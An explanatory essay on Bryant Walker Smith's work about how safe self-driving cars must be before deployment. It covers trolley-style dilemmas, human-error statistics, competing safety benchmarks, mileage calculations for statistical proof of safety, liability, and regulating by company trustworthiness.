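# Bryant Walker Smith on how safe automated driving must be

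## The claim of perfect driving and the comparison with human drivers

Bryant Walker Smith is a lawyer and engineer at the University of South Carolina who has written about the safety and regulation of self-driving cars since 2012. He worked as a transportation engineer before going into law. According to his biography at Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (CIS), he taught the first law course on the subject and co-wrote the levels of driving automation, an influential scale for classifying such systems. In his work on safety, he often asks how safe a self-driving car must be before a company puts it on public roads, and how anyone outside the company could find out whether it is that safe.

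In automated driving, the system needs no attentive human driver while it is on. In driver assistance, the system steers or brakes, but a human must still watch the road. Product names can hide this difference. In 2025 Smith wrote an article about Tesla's use of the name "Full Self-Driving" for a driver assistance system. In his summary of the article in *Publications*, the annotated list of his work, Smith writes that developers and regulators, including Tesla, broadly agree that "self-driving" refers only to a system whose user need not pay attention.

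A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. The human benchmark is the crash rate for human drivers, which an automated vehicle has to beat. The comparison is fair only if the test miles are representative, meaning that their roads, weather and traffic match those of the human driving. A million miles on dry suburban streets are poor evidence about a northern winter. A mediocre system can also go a long way without a crash by luck. The confidence level limits how often such luck leads to a wrong conclusion. At 99 percent, the method would judge a system that is no safer than the benchmark to be safer at most one time in a hundred.

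### "Always does the right thing"

In *Driving at Perfection* (March 2012), Smith discussed three remarks reportedly made by people close to Google's self-driving car project, which later became the robotaxi company Waymo. The remarks were that "nothing is going to catch this car by surprise", that Google had designed its cars to avoid the situations that force people into last-minute value judgments, and that the car "always does the right thing". Smith thought they made the cars, and hence their designers, sound technically and morally infallible, though he acknowledged that probably nobody had meant that.

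Smith's technical objection is that systems fail, as engineers and lawyers both know, so nobody can credibly promise a car that will handle every situation. He proposed asking instead whether computers drive better than humans. That question can be answered in principle, but he estimated that Google's cars would have to drive themselves more than 725,000 representative miles without a crash to settle it, or 300 million if only fatal crashes counted.

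The moral objection starts with an example in which you are driving on a narrow mountain road between two big trucks when the brakes of the truck behind you fail. You can stay in your lane and be crushed, veer right off a cliff, or veer left into a motorcyclist. Smith asked what "the right thing" would be, and whether engineers, companies, regulators, lawyers or consumers should decide it. A human driver makes the choice in the moment, but for an automated car someone may have made it long before, perhaps without noticing.

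Even if it is rare, the example counts against the claim of perfect driving, because no car can always take the clearly right option if even one situation lacks one. Smith also made the more ordinary point that engineers replace one set of problems with another and hope the new set is smaller. He mentioned antilock brakes, which, without electronic stability control, lower the risk of a fatal collision for people outside the vehicle and may raise it for those inside. The designer has then moved risk from some people to others, even though nobody on the road faces a dilemma.

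### What became of the dilemma

The mountain road is a variant of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in philosophy about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. By the end of 2014, journalists, regulators and academics were asking Smith "who to kill" more than any other question, and one of his working groups had briefly listed the trolley problem among the most significant barriers to full automation. In *Slow Down That Runaway Ethical Trolley*, Smith (2015) stood by his original point that engineers should not presume that they always know the right choice, but he called such dilemmas overhyped. He now wrote that the fundamental ethical question was "How safe is safe enough?", or how to balance caution and urgency while tens of thousands of Americans die on the roads every year.

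Smith had practical reasons for giving the dilemma less priority. Once automated cars are good enough to replace human drivers widely, they should very rarely have to choose among victims, and they can often avoid such choices by driving carefully or reduce the harm by stopping quickly. Unlike the decision-maker in the thought experiment, a car also can't be sure how many people are in the next vehicle, what another driver is about to do, or how much harm a swerve would cause. Smith therefore leaned towards giving weight to general rules in an emergency, such as slowing down, avoiding humans, avoiding obstacles and staying in the lane, and accepting that the rules will sometimes produce a bad result.

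This is close to the second Google remark, about designing cars to avoid last-minute value judgments, but Smith also admitted that avoidance will sometimes fail. His rules still involve a value judgment, because whoever gives "avoid humans" more weight than "stay in the lane" has already ranked some harms above others. His 2012 question about who should decide therefore remains open.

Smith returned to the choice between harms in his 2017 article "The Trolley and the Pinto". According to the summary in his list, the article replaces that choice with one between risks. A car passing a cyclist might be an example. Every extra foot of room lowers the cyclist's risk and may raise the passenger's, and the car makes that trade-off thousands of times a day with nobody hurt. The article also warns that such calculations could inflame a jury or the public. The Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s,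 was notorious because people believed Ford had weighed the cost of a safer fuel tank against the cost of burn deaths. A developer that records its trade-offs is being careful, but the record may also become a plaintiff's best evidence. By 2021 Smith and several co-authors were proposing tests of everyday common sense in place of driverless dilemmas.

### What human error proves

Arguments for automated driving often start from the claim that human error causes about nine in ten crashes. Smith (2013) collected the sources for this claim in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes*. A 1979 American study found that human errors and deficiencies were a definite or probable cause of 90 to 93 percent of the incidents it examined. A 1980 British study put the share at 95 percent, and a 2001 American study put it at 99 percent. The share is 93 percent in a 2008 survey by NHTSA, the US road safety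 agency, but readers have to calculate it from the survey's totals.

These studies measured different things. The British figure includes errors by pedestrians. NHTSA's survey assigned each crash one "critical reason", often the last failure in a chain of events, but NHTSA warned that this reason may not be the cause of the crash. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) complained that organisations went on citing human error as the cause despite this warning, starting with the US transportation secretary, Elaine Chao, on television in 2018.

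Smith called the claim a fine place to start a discussion of automation but the wrong place to end one. He noted that humans can be amazing drivers, that people can misuse automated vehicles, and that automation shifts some error from the driver to the designer.

Suppose 90 of 100 crashes involve human error. Putting a computer in the driver's seat does not eliminate all 90, because some of those errors are made by pedestrians or by people still driving other cars. The computer will also have crashes of its own, which surveys of human driving could not have counted. If it prevents 70 crashes and adds 40, 70 remain, a reduction of 30 percent rather than 90. If it adds 80, the roads become more dangerous. The computer might also prevent some of the other 10 crashes, since a car with better sensors might avoid a crash that no attentive human could have. Crash surveys also leave out the crashes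 that human drivers prevented. The statistic supports the claim that there is a lot of room for improvement, but it doesn't show that any particular system will achieve it.

### Safer than which human?

"Safer than a human" leaves at least three things unspecified, and the first is which crashes to count. For his 2012 benchmark, Smith used rough figures for 2009 of 11 million crashes of all kinds, 1.7 vehicles per crash, and three trillion miles of driving, which give one crashed vehicle every 160,000 miles. But police reports covered only 5.5 million of those crashes, and counting only these changes the benchmark to one vehicle every 320,000 miles. A car that comfortably beats the first figure could therefore fail to meet the second if police reports record all of its own crashes. Smith also wondered whether total crashes are a useful measure of safety, as opposed to crashes that injure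 or kill, but he left that question open.

The comparison also depends on driving conditions, and Smith did not know whether Google's test miles included an unusual share of city streets, extreme weather or odd events. Human drivers' safety is also hard to measure in a single town. In *Automated Vehicles* (2026), a consultation on the safety standard for self-driving vehicles, Britain's Department for Transport says that safety varies by type of road, local data are thin, official statistics may miss some collisions, and some police forces' records have been unreliable.

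The third blank is which driver the vehicle is compared with. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform in Britain, had proposed three options: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an at-fault accident, and the average driver, whom the vehicle would have to outperform overall. Parliament chose the first. Section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the government to frame its principles so that authorised vehicles are either as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" or safer. The Department for Transport has proposed "as safe". It argues that this standard is already above the average, because average drivers include people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired, and that a higher standard would delay the vehicles and their benefits.

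There is no measured crash rate for careful and competent drivers, because police forces record collisions but nobody records the miles that sober, attentive, law-abiding people drive between them. The department wants any human data in a comparison to come from such drivers, but it has declined to set a numerical target, partly because Britain has too little automated driving for statistically significant results and partly because collision figures become available only after a vehicle is on the road. It would instead look at behaviour, including control of the vehicle, anticipation of hazards and obedience to traffic rules. The British standard is stricter than the average-driver test and harder to check by counting crashes.

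How safely the average human drives depends on the country. Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, told a US Senate committee that about 100 Americans die in traffic every day and that driving in the United States is, per mile, twice as dangerous as in Canada and Australia. In his spoken version, *Opening Statement of Professor Bryant Walker Smith* (2026), he said "twice as deadly". He added that as a South Carolinian he is ten times likelier to die in a crash than his friends in the United Kingdom. That comparison needs more care because it concerns one state and Smith gave no denominator. If he meant deaths per resident, it reflects how far people drive as well as how dangerous each mile is.

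By Smith's per-mile ratio, an automated car that halved the American death rate would only match human drivers in Canada. Smith did not propose Canada as a benchmark, and it would be an awkward one because its rate reflects Canadian roads and vehicles as well as Canadian drivers. His point was about policy. He said that these countries have no "vast secret fleet" of automated vehicles, and that Americans are dying because their country is careless about road safety generally. In *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* (Smith, 2026), he attributed Europe's lead partly to safety requirements for new vehicles that the United States lacks. If so, the American benchmark is low partly by choice, and better road policy would raise it for both human drivers and robotaxis.

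Smith told the senators in 2026 that he would not advise a community to ban automated vehicles because, in his best-known line, "we should be concerned about automated driving but terrified about conventional driving". He had been saying something similar for over a decade. In *Popular Science* in June 2015 he was terrified of "today's cars", and in an undated press item, Stanford CIS's *Autonomous cars aren't perfect, but how safe must they be?*, of "today's drivers". The 2026 wording is broader and covers both cars and drivers. At the same hearing, though, he also said that any crash is "a failure and unacceptable" and that the bar has to keep rising, according to the trucking magazine Land Line.

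Others want to start with a far higher bar. In June 2026 Families for Safe Streets, an American group of people who have lost relatives in crashes or seen them badly hurt, published a framework, *Safety First, Always*. Its Gain & Guard Rule would require a company to show two things before full commercial deployment. The first is at least a tenfold reduction in fatality, injury and crash rates compared with human driving, averaged over all the conditions in which the vehicle may operate. The second is no increase in those rates under any single condition, so that good results on freeways can't offset bad ones in a particular district. Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) compares settling for parity with humans to asking whether a new seat belt performs as well as no seat belt.

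Andrew Miller, who discloses that he contributed to the framework, defended it in *Ten Times Safer* (Changing Lanes, 2026). He wrote that "competent and careful" sounds reasonable until one remembers that human driving killed more than 40,000 people and injured roughly 2.4 million on American roads in 2023. But those figures cover all American drivers, including drunk ones, so they are a strong argument against using the average driver as a benchmark and a much weaker one against using the careful driver.

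Miller also argued that the tenfold standard is within reach, because Waymo reports 94 percent fewer serious-injury crashes and 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same cities. A tenfold reduction means 90 percent fewer crashes, and the rule requires that for both categories. On these figures, Waymo meets the standard for serious injuries but not for injuries overall, where 82 percent is between a fivefold and a sixfold reduction.

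The objection Miller takes most seriously comes from the research institute RAND. Its researchers modelled deployment policies in 2017 and found that releasing cars only somewhat better than human drivers saves more lives over thirty years than waiting for nearly perfect ones. The framework addresses part of this objection by letting weaker systems run under supervision in stages, with twofold and fourfold improvement as example thresholds. The number of lives still lost by waiting would depend on how much driving the early stages allow.

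Miller himself has a reservation about the second half of the rule. The United States has roughly one road death per hundred million vehicle-miles, so a single district or type of weather will produce too few deaths to distinguish a dangerous system from an unlucky one. The safer the cars become, the more miles the test requires. He would judge safety in each set of conditions by more frequent events: injuries, crashes, insurance claims, and illegal driving that happened to hurt nobody.

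## How many miles it takes to show that a car is safer

Miller's reservation rests on a calculation that anyone can redo. Smith had already done it in 2012, when he estimated how far Google's cars would have to drive without a crash to show that they were safer.

Suppose an automated car is as likely to crash as a human driver, with a chance r of crashing in any one mile. Its chance of driving one mile without a crash is 1 − r, so its chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ. When r is tiny, this is almost exactly the exponential exp(−rn). For his estimate, Smith used the Poisson distribution, which describes rare events that happen independently at a steady rate and gives the same expression for the chance of no events.

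At 99 percent confidence, a car no safer than the benchmark may achieve a clean record at most one time in a hundred, so exp(−rn) has to be 0.01 or less. Solving for n at any confidence level C gives the crash-free miles needed:

n = −ln(1 − C) / r

The numerator is about 4.6 at 99 percent confidence and 3.0 at 95 percent. So the car must travel about 4.6 times the average distance between a human driver's crashes for 99 percent confidence, or about 3 times that distance for 95 percent.

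### Smith's two totals

Smith derived his benchmark of one crashed vehicle every 160,000 miles from 18.7 million crashed vehicles in three trillion miles. Showing that a car is safer with 99 percent confidence takes 4.605 times that distance, or about 737,000 miles. Smith's figure of "more than 725,000" is slightly lower, probably because he used an unrounded mileage just under three trillion (2.95 trillion gives about 726,000). The difference hardly matters, since he called his analysis cursory.

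At the time, Google's cars had reportedly covered about 200,000 miles in which safety drivers sometimes took over, but only 1,000 miles entirely on their own. Even without a crash, those distances would have been weak evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers. A car exactly as crash-prone as human drivers would have a 29 percent chance of covering 200,000 miles without a crash, and a better than 99 percent chance of covering 1,000.

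Smith did not show how he calculated the 300 million miles he gave for fatal crashes, but the formula can be worked backwards to find the rate it implies. Dividing 300 million by 4.605 gives one event every 65 million miles, or about 46,000 events in three trillion miles. That is too many to be deaths, since Smith quoted NHTSA's figure of approximately 30,000 deaths for 2009 in *Automated Driving & Product Liability* (2017). It is about right for vehicles in fatal crashes, if each crash involved one and a half vehicles on average, and Smith had also counted vehicles in his figure for all crashes.

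### RAND's calculation

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (April 2016), did a similar calculation for RAND, but they counted deaths. The 32,719 road deaths of 2013 come to 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that its rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

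RAND's total is close to Smith's 300 million miles mostly by coincidence. Smith used a higher confidence level, which raises the requirement by about half, but he also counted a more frequent event, which lowers it. At 99 percent confidence, RAND's total would be 422 million miles, and at 95 percent, Smith's would be 195 million.

Smith's unit is arguably the better one for a test fleet. Suppose an automated car and an ordinary car collide and one person dies. That death counts in both the national death rate and the fleet's, but the national rate includes the miles of both vehicles, while the fleet's includes only the fleet's miles. Holding the fleet to 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is therefore stricter than holding it to the human average, unless each death is divided between the vehicles involved.

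The two calculations seem to be independent. Kalra and Paddock list nothing by Smith in their references. A later RAND paper, Fraade-Blanar and Kalra's *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards* (2017), cites a 2015 chapter of his, but for the points that automated vehicles won't eliminate crashes and that manufacturers could make a case for their product's safety. In a 2017 article, Smith wrote that no company had logged the "hundreds of millions of miles" that might allow a statistical comparison. That figure fits RAND's total and his own 2012 total equally well. The formula is standard in reliability engineering. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the international standard ISO 21448 uses it to determine when a road test may stop.

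### What a death does to the total

Real fleets will eventually have fatal crashes. If the test allows one death, a car no safer than the benchmark has a probability of passing of exp(−rn) × (1 + rn), which is the probability of zero or one deaths. Setting this to 0.05 gives rn = 4.74, so RAND's requirement rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Allowing a second death raises it to about 578 million.

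The company has to choose its mileage target before it starts. If it plans to stop at 275 million miles after a clean run, but to carry on to 435 million after one death, it gives itself two chances to pass. A fleet no safer than human drivers would then pass 7.6 percent of the time instead of 5 percent. A death may also require more than the extra 160 million miles. Under the ISO procedure, if the system behaves hazardously during the test, the developer may have to modify it and start again, depending on how severe the outcome could have been.

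### Proving a modest improvement

A car can be safer than human drivers and still be likely to fail the clean-run test. A car with 20 percent fewer deaths per mile would have only a 9 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and even one with half the human death rate would have only a 22 percent chance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive to estimate its rate to within 20 percent, and how far to show that it is better than human drivers if it really is 20 percent better. The second calculation uses 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. All three rows of their results use 95 percent confidence.

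| What the test should show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no events | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Better than human drivers, if truly 20 percent better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

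Over the 11 billion miles in the last row, the expected number of deaths is 99 for the automated fleet and 124 for human drivers. The test needs that many deaths because chance alone could easily produce a gap of one or two deaths. If the car is only 5 percent better, the test needs 215 billion miles.

Other accounts of the same work, including the one by Fraade-Blanar and Kalra, give 5 billion miles for a 20 percent improvement. This number also comes from *Driving to Safety*, but it is for a test with only 50 percent power. A fleet that really was 20 percent safer would have an even chance of failing that test after 5 billion miles.

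Showing that a car is safer than human drivers takes far fewer miles if the car is much safer. A blog reply to RAND, *No, you don't need to drive a billion miles*, pointed this out, though its author didn't expect the first cars to be ten times better than humans. Kalra and Paddock's formula is unreliable for such a car, because it uses an approximation that they recommend only when more than 30 events are likely. For a car with a tenth of the human death rate, the formula gives about 70 million miles, which can't be right, because it takes 275 million even with no deaths. The exact Poisson calculation, with one death allowed, gives 435 million miles, less than a twentieth of 11 billion. The car would then have a 92 percent chance of passing.

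### What the calculation takes for granted

All these totals assume that the test miles are representative. If a company tests only where human drivers have half the national death rate, the proper benchmark is half as high, and the distance the car must drive without a death doubles to 550 million miles. If the company keeps the national benchmark anyway, a car no better than the local drivers will look twice as safe as humans. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Koopman (2025) warned that companies have an incentive to pick a baseline in this way. Kalra and Paddock used national rates because they were considering vehicles that can drive anywhere, and they said other vehicles would need other benchmarks. Driving more miles on the same easy roads would not solve the problem, since the car might never encounter the situations it handles badly.

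Smith also required the cars to drive "by themselves". When a safety driver takes over, nobody can observe whether the car would have crashed. Kalra and Paddock noted that developers can analyse afterwards what the car would have done, but the result is an estimate. Leaving out the takeovers makes the car look safer than it is, while counting each one as a crash makes it look more dangerous than it is.

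The formula also assumes a constant crash rate, so the car should stay the same throughout the test, but no developer would leave its software unchanged for 12.5 years. In the journal version of their study, *Driving to safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock added that improving the car during testing may require even more miles, because the technology will have changed. Koopman argues that every software update potentially invalidates the earlier experience. Current fleets already face this problem. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) divides Waymo's crashes from a period of less than a year among three software versions. Discarding all the old miles after a minor update seems excessive, but counting them as if nothing had changed is also wrong. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra wrote in 2017 that a statistical method for combining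 old and new data would have to be developed.

The Poisson formula also assumes that crashes are independent. Smith wrote in 2017 that one developer's cars would act less like many individual drivers and more like a single driver. He meant this mainly as an advantage, since the developer can correct all of them at once. But a thousand cars can make the same mistake on the same day if a faulty update or an unusual storm reaches the whole fleet. Crashes then come in clusters, and a long period without them is weaker evidence of safety than the formula implies.

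The number of miles needed also depends on which crashes are counted. Kalra and Paddock gave a human rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, or an estimated 382 with unreported ones included. To show that it matches human drivers, an automated car would have to drive 1.6 million miles without a crash using the first figure, and about 780,000 using the second. IIHS, the American insurers' road safety institute, points out that reporting rules are stricter for automated cars. Since 2014, California has required companies testing them to report damage of any amount, whereas human drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if the damage exceeds $1,000. Comparing the two sets of reports directly makes automated cars look worse than they are.

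Finally, the human death rate changes over time. It fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, which raises the distance automated cars must drive without a death from 173 million miles to 275 million. Kalra and Paddock treated this rate as a known, fixed number to keep their totals as low as possible. Allowing for uncertainty in the rate would make the totals larger.

### Can crashes and injuries stand in for deaths?

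The number of miles a fleet must drive without an event to show that it matches human drivers is inversely proportional to their rate of that event. Human drivers have about 70 reported injuries and 170 reported crashes for every death, so a fleet can show that it matches them on injuries in about a seventieth of the distance it needs for deaths.

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's cars drove about 1.3 million miles under supervision and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. At the national rate, one reported injury would be expected over that distance, so the record does not show whether the cars were safer or less safe than human drivers. In RAND's press release, *Autonomous vehicles cannot be test-driven enough miles to demonstrate their safety* (2016), Paddock said that even 10 million miles would not allow statistical conclusions about safety. That is true of deaths but too strong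 for injuries. If each of the two crashes is counted as one injury, reaching a total of about 8.2 million miles without a third injury could have shown with 95 percent confidence that Google's cars at least matched the human rate, provided the other assumptions held.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites one such comparison made since then, over 7.1 million driverless Waymo miles, which found an 80 percent lower rate of crashes with reported injuries but only a 55 percent lower rate of police-reported crashes. At the human drivers' rate, there would be about 0.08 deaths over that distance, so the study could not have compared deaths directly. The difference between the two reductions is also a reason not to assume that deaths will fall by either percentage.

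Crash rates and death rates don't move together among human drivers. In his 2017 article, Smith noted that the American rate of police-reported crashes had begun to rise before the rates of injuries and deaths did, which would fit riskier driving in safer vehicles. In 2014, people without seatbelts were 13 percent of travellers but nearly half of those killed, and 31 percent of deaths involved alcohol impairment. An automated car that eliminates drunk driving and doesn't move until everyone has buckled up might therefore reduce deaths by more than it reduces crashes. Another might prevent thousands of minor parking collisions but occasionally fail to detect a pedestrian at 60 miles per hour, giving it an excellent crash rate but a worse death rate than human drivers. Fewer injuries, especially serious ones, are a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but they don't rule out a rare, lethal fault.

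### Evidence before release

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety", because test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before a car goes on sale. They proposed adding accelerated testing, simulation, mathematical modelling, tests of particular scenarios, closer testing of hardware and software, and pilot studies in which developers, insurers, government and consumers share the liability. Even all of these methods might not show whether a car is safe before its release, so they also wanted regulators to plan from the start to revise their rules as evidence comes in.

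Fraade-Blanar and Kalra turned that idea into a scheme of gradual release. A company would first present evidence from tests and then deploy a limited number of vehicles, and regulators would raise the limit as the fleet met safety thresholds. In one of their examples, 20,000 vehicles drive 12,000 miles each in a year, for a total of 240 million miles. They thought this was enough to detect a difference in deaths above 55 percent. That is too optimistic for showing that a fleet is safer with 95 percent confidence, since even 240 million miles with no deaths would give only about 93 percent. But that mileage would be plenty for judging crashes and injuries, and regulators could stop a bad fleet while it was still small. The drawback is that the public shares the road with the cars while the evidence accumulates.

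In an undated press item, Stanford CIS's *How Self-Driving Car Makers Measure Their Own Progress*, Smith said that no company was likely to drive enough miles to prove statistically that its system was as capable as a human, so everybody would have to take a leap of faith, "or at least a hop". In 2026 he told senators that directly establishing a system's safety takes "literally millions of miles" of real-world experience. That is the right order of magnitude for crashes and injuries but far too low for deaths. Because direct proof takes so many miles, Smith wants regulators to look at the company's trustworthiness.

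## From reasonable safety to trust in the company

In *The Reasonable Self-Driving Car* (2013), a guest post on the legal blog Volokh Conspiracy, Smith was still looking for a standard that the car itself, rather than the company, could meet. He thought a self-driving car would be ready once society regarded it as reasonably safe, because until then responsible engineers would not approve it and responsible companies would not sell it. In a set of slides, *Evolution of the Reasonable Automated Vehicle*, he predicted that the law would follow too.

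In the post, Smith considered three standards and found a drawback in each. If automated cars only have to beat human drivers on average, they may kill some people whom a human driver would not have killed. If they have to match a perfect human driver in every manoeuvre, the public goes without cars that would have reduced total deaths. The third standard, matching a human and a vehicle working together, might leave people monitoring their machines indefinitely, a task at which even trained airline pilots sometimes fail. Smith did not choose among the standards. He added that one sensational crash could lead to more deaths than it caused directly, by putting people off a technology safer than human driving, though early crashes could also save lives by showing engineers what to fix.

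Smith suspected that demonstrating reasonable safety might be harder than defining it, partly because of the number of miles the cars would have to drive. So he became interested in evidence about how a company designs its cars. An agency might, for example, ask a developer to show its engineering competence, safety record and financial solvency before testing or selling anything. This would favour established companies over start-ups, but Smith thought it might be prudent to have companies with reputations at stake vouch for the cars first. He also accepted that a careful process occasionally produces a dangerous product.

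A year or two later, in the slides *Developing Danger*, Smith separated the two problems. He asked what reasonable safety is, what reasonable assurance of it is, and who gives that assurance. In an abstract with the same title, he answered that developers should "define and then demonstrate reasonable risk", at least where a failure could gravely and irreversibly harm people who aren't using the product.

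Smith introduced the method in a 2015 book chapter, "Regulation and the Risk of Inaction", and called it delegating the safety case. A safety case is a developer's structured argument, with evidence, that its system is acceptably safe. Under Smith's procedure, the company publishes a safety case documenting its design, its testing and its plans for monitoring the product. The regulator and other interested parties comment, and the company answers them in public. If the regulator finds the case reasonable, the company certifies that its product adheres to it and starts selling.

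The approach is attractive because regulators don't have to work out in advance what every kind of automated car should be able to do. But the company proposes the standard by which others will judge it, so the approach depends heavily on how well outsiders can question the company's case.

### Judging a car after a crash

In his 2017 article on product liability, Smith predicted that, when somebody is hurt, an automated system would count as having performed unreasonably if either a human driver or a comparable automated system "could have done better under the same circumstances". The comparison with a human reflects what buyers expect, since a buyer probably assumes the car will drive at least as well as she would. The comparison with other systems gets stricter as the technology improves.

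Smith gave the example of a driver who runs a stop sign and hits a car that had the right of way. Nobody would normally blame the second driver. But if the second car was driving itself, a jury might expect it to have noticed that the other car wasn't slowing down and got out of the way. Both comparisons concern only that crash. Smith wrote that it would generally be irrelevant whether the system had prevented tens of thousands of injuries elsewhere.

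This was a forecast of how plaintiffs would argue and courts would reason. A writer quoted in Stanford CIS's *Setting the standard of liability for self-driving cars* took it as a claim about when manufacturers should be liable, which is a stronger thing to say. But Smith soon built both comparisons into his own answer to "How safe is safe enough?" In slides for a meeting in Ottawa in June 2019, Smith (2019) divided the question in two. Retrospective safety, judged after deployment, has three conditions, and a vehicle must meet them all:

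- It must be "at least as safe as a human in the maneuver".
- It must be "at least as safe as a comparable AV", that is, a comparable automated vehicle.
- It must be "safer than the last AV that failed".

Prospective safety, judged before deployment, means "reasonable confidence that the AV developer is worthy of our trust".

The last retrospective condition is new, and Smith did not explain it in detail. Read literally, it is easy to meet whenever the last vehicle to fail was a bad one. It makes more sense if the new vehicle has to be safer in the way that the earlier one failed. A company could then not excuse repeating a mistake that another company had already made in public.

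### A fleet with half the crashes

Suppose human drivers would have 100 crashes over some distance, and an automated fleet has 50 over the same distance on the same roads. In one of the 50, a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van and the car hits her. An attentive driver would have seen her feet under the van and slowed down.

The fleet easily passes a test of average risk, but the car fails Smith's retrospective test because a human would have been safer in that manoeuvre, and the 50 avoided crashes don't make up for that. The fleet doesn't have to leave the road as a result, since it can still be well worth having. But the company owes the pedestrian compensation for the wrong and the public an explanation, and the regulator has to reconsider whether the company deserves confidence.

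The 2019 wording doesn't make clear which human or which manoeuvre it means. Suppose that human drivers, who are often inattentive, hit a pedestrian once in every million encounters of a given kind, and the fleet once in every two million. The fleet is then safer than humans at that type of manoeuvre, even if a human could have avoided a particular crash. Smith's 2017 test clearly counts that crash as a failure, but his 2019 test does so only if "a human" means an attentive one and "the maneuver" means the one that led to the crash.

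Koopman and the law professor William Widen make a different argument against the average test in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Net risk is the harm from crashes a system causes minus the harm from crashes it prevents. They want deployment decisions to account for legal, regulatory and wider ethical issues as well, because net risk can fall even when a system drives negligently or shifts risk onto vulnerable people.

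They and Smith largely agree about negligent driving, which is what went wrong in the example. But Smith's retrospective test could miss a transfer of risk, because it considers one crash at a time and the pattern appears only when someone sorts the crashes by victim. Suppose the 100 human crashes injure 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, while the fleet's 50 crashes injure 20 occupants and 30 pedestrians. Total injuries have halved, but pedestrian injuries have risen by half. A regulator who cares about both problems needs to review individual crashes and also compare injuries by type of victim.

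### Could the test keep good cars off the road?

Judging each manoeuvre separately may block cars that would save lives on balance, as Smith himself had pointed out in 2013. Applying the test only after a crash reduces this risk, since no car has to pass it before release. But companies can anticipate lawsuits, and Smith acknowledged in 2017 that liability could conceivably raise prices and slow adoption, and so lead to injuries that the technology would have prevented.

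He concluded that existing product liability law was nonetheless "probably compatible" with the adoption of automated driving. Companies would pay for a larger share of crashes than carmakers do now, but there should be fewer crashes to pay for. To estimate the cost, he supposed that all American driving was automated, that crashes would otherwise cost society $975 billion a year, and that the industry paid 54 percent of whatever crash costs remained. The industry would then pay about 8 cents per mile if automation halved crash costs, and 17 cents if it made no difference to safety.

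Smith admitted that the 54 percent was essentially arbitrary, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on it. Even if the industry paid for everything, the bill with crash costs halved would be about 15 cents per mile, within the 8 to 18 cents that Americans had paid for fuel since 1990. A robotaxi company could add that to its fares. A manufacturer that sold its cars outright would have a harder time, because under Smith's original assumptions it would need to add about $15,000 to the price of each new car.

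These averages are less comforting for the first company to deploy, which can't spread its costs over three trillion miles a year and doesn't know what juries will award. Smith treated this uncertainty as separate from the expected cost and thought it could delay a release by itself. To test whether liability was really the obstacle, he suggested that a reluctant developer could show the public its finished system and promise to release it if lawmakers changed particular rules. Volvo, Google and Daimler had publicly said they would accept liability. Smith thought they were mostly acknowledging existing law, but their statements count against the idea that the law made deployment impossible.

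So the objection is weak against a rule about who pays after a crash, but much stronger against the same rule as a condition for a licence. Smith saw this difference in his 2015 chapter, where he wrote that it may be prudent to accept some failures to get larger successes sooner, and that courts might sometimes give more weight to the argument that designing for every extreme would add complexity and delay.

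The distinction also helps explain his remark to the Senate that any crash is "a failure and unacceptable", which sounds like the demand for perfection he had rejected in 2012. In his written testimony for the same hearing, he said that automated vehicles "will not be perfect" but that a company can still do right when its technology fails. On this reading, "unacceptable" describes how a company should treat a crash. His statement that the bar must keep rising resembles the 2019 condition about the last vehicle that failed. The remark is still stricter than the formula, because it covers even crashes in which probably no human or comparable system could have done better, such as when a drunk driver hits a robotaxi waiting at a red light.

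### The argument for looking at the company

Smith's case to the Senate in February 2026 can be set out in four steps:

1. The companies that develop and deploy automated vehicles are the drivers, so a vehicle is only as safe as the companies responsible for it.
2. Proving directly that a system is safe takes millions of miles of real-world experience.
3. Regulators need to predict its performance before that experience exists.
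4. They therefore need a proxy, and the best one is the trustworthiness of the company.

The first step is partly a choice of words. In 2016 NHTSA told Google that, for the purposes of federal vehicle standards, it would treat the self-driving system itself as the driver. Smith prefers to call the company the driver, which acts through its machines and also through people, such as the remote staff who help a stuck car. Smith and Matthew Wansley, another legal scholar, add in *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) that all of a company's robotaxis run copies of roughly the same system and so, in a sense, have the same driver. The company's decisions about maintenance, updates and staffing therefore affect safety. But "only as safe as the companies" is a stronger claim, since a company's honesty does not determine the quality of its engineers or its system.

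The mileage calculations support the second step. The third step holds on the first day of deployment, but regulators don't have to decide everything that day. If they let a fleet grow in stages, as Fraade-Blanar and Kalra proposed, they can give less weight to the company's character as injury data come in.

Smith gave the senators too little support for the word "best" in the conclusion. Simulations, track tests and supervised driving are proxies too, and he did not compare them with trustworthiness. He could make a good argument by pointing out that the company produces most of that other evidence, so a regulator who relies on it is already relying on the company's honesty. In his written answers to senators, Smith insisted that safety data be available and verifiable and include failures as well as successes.

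### What a trustworthy company does

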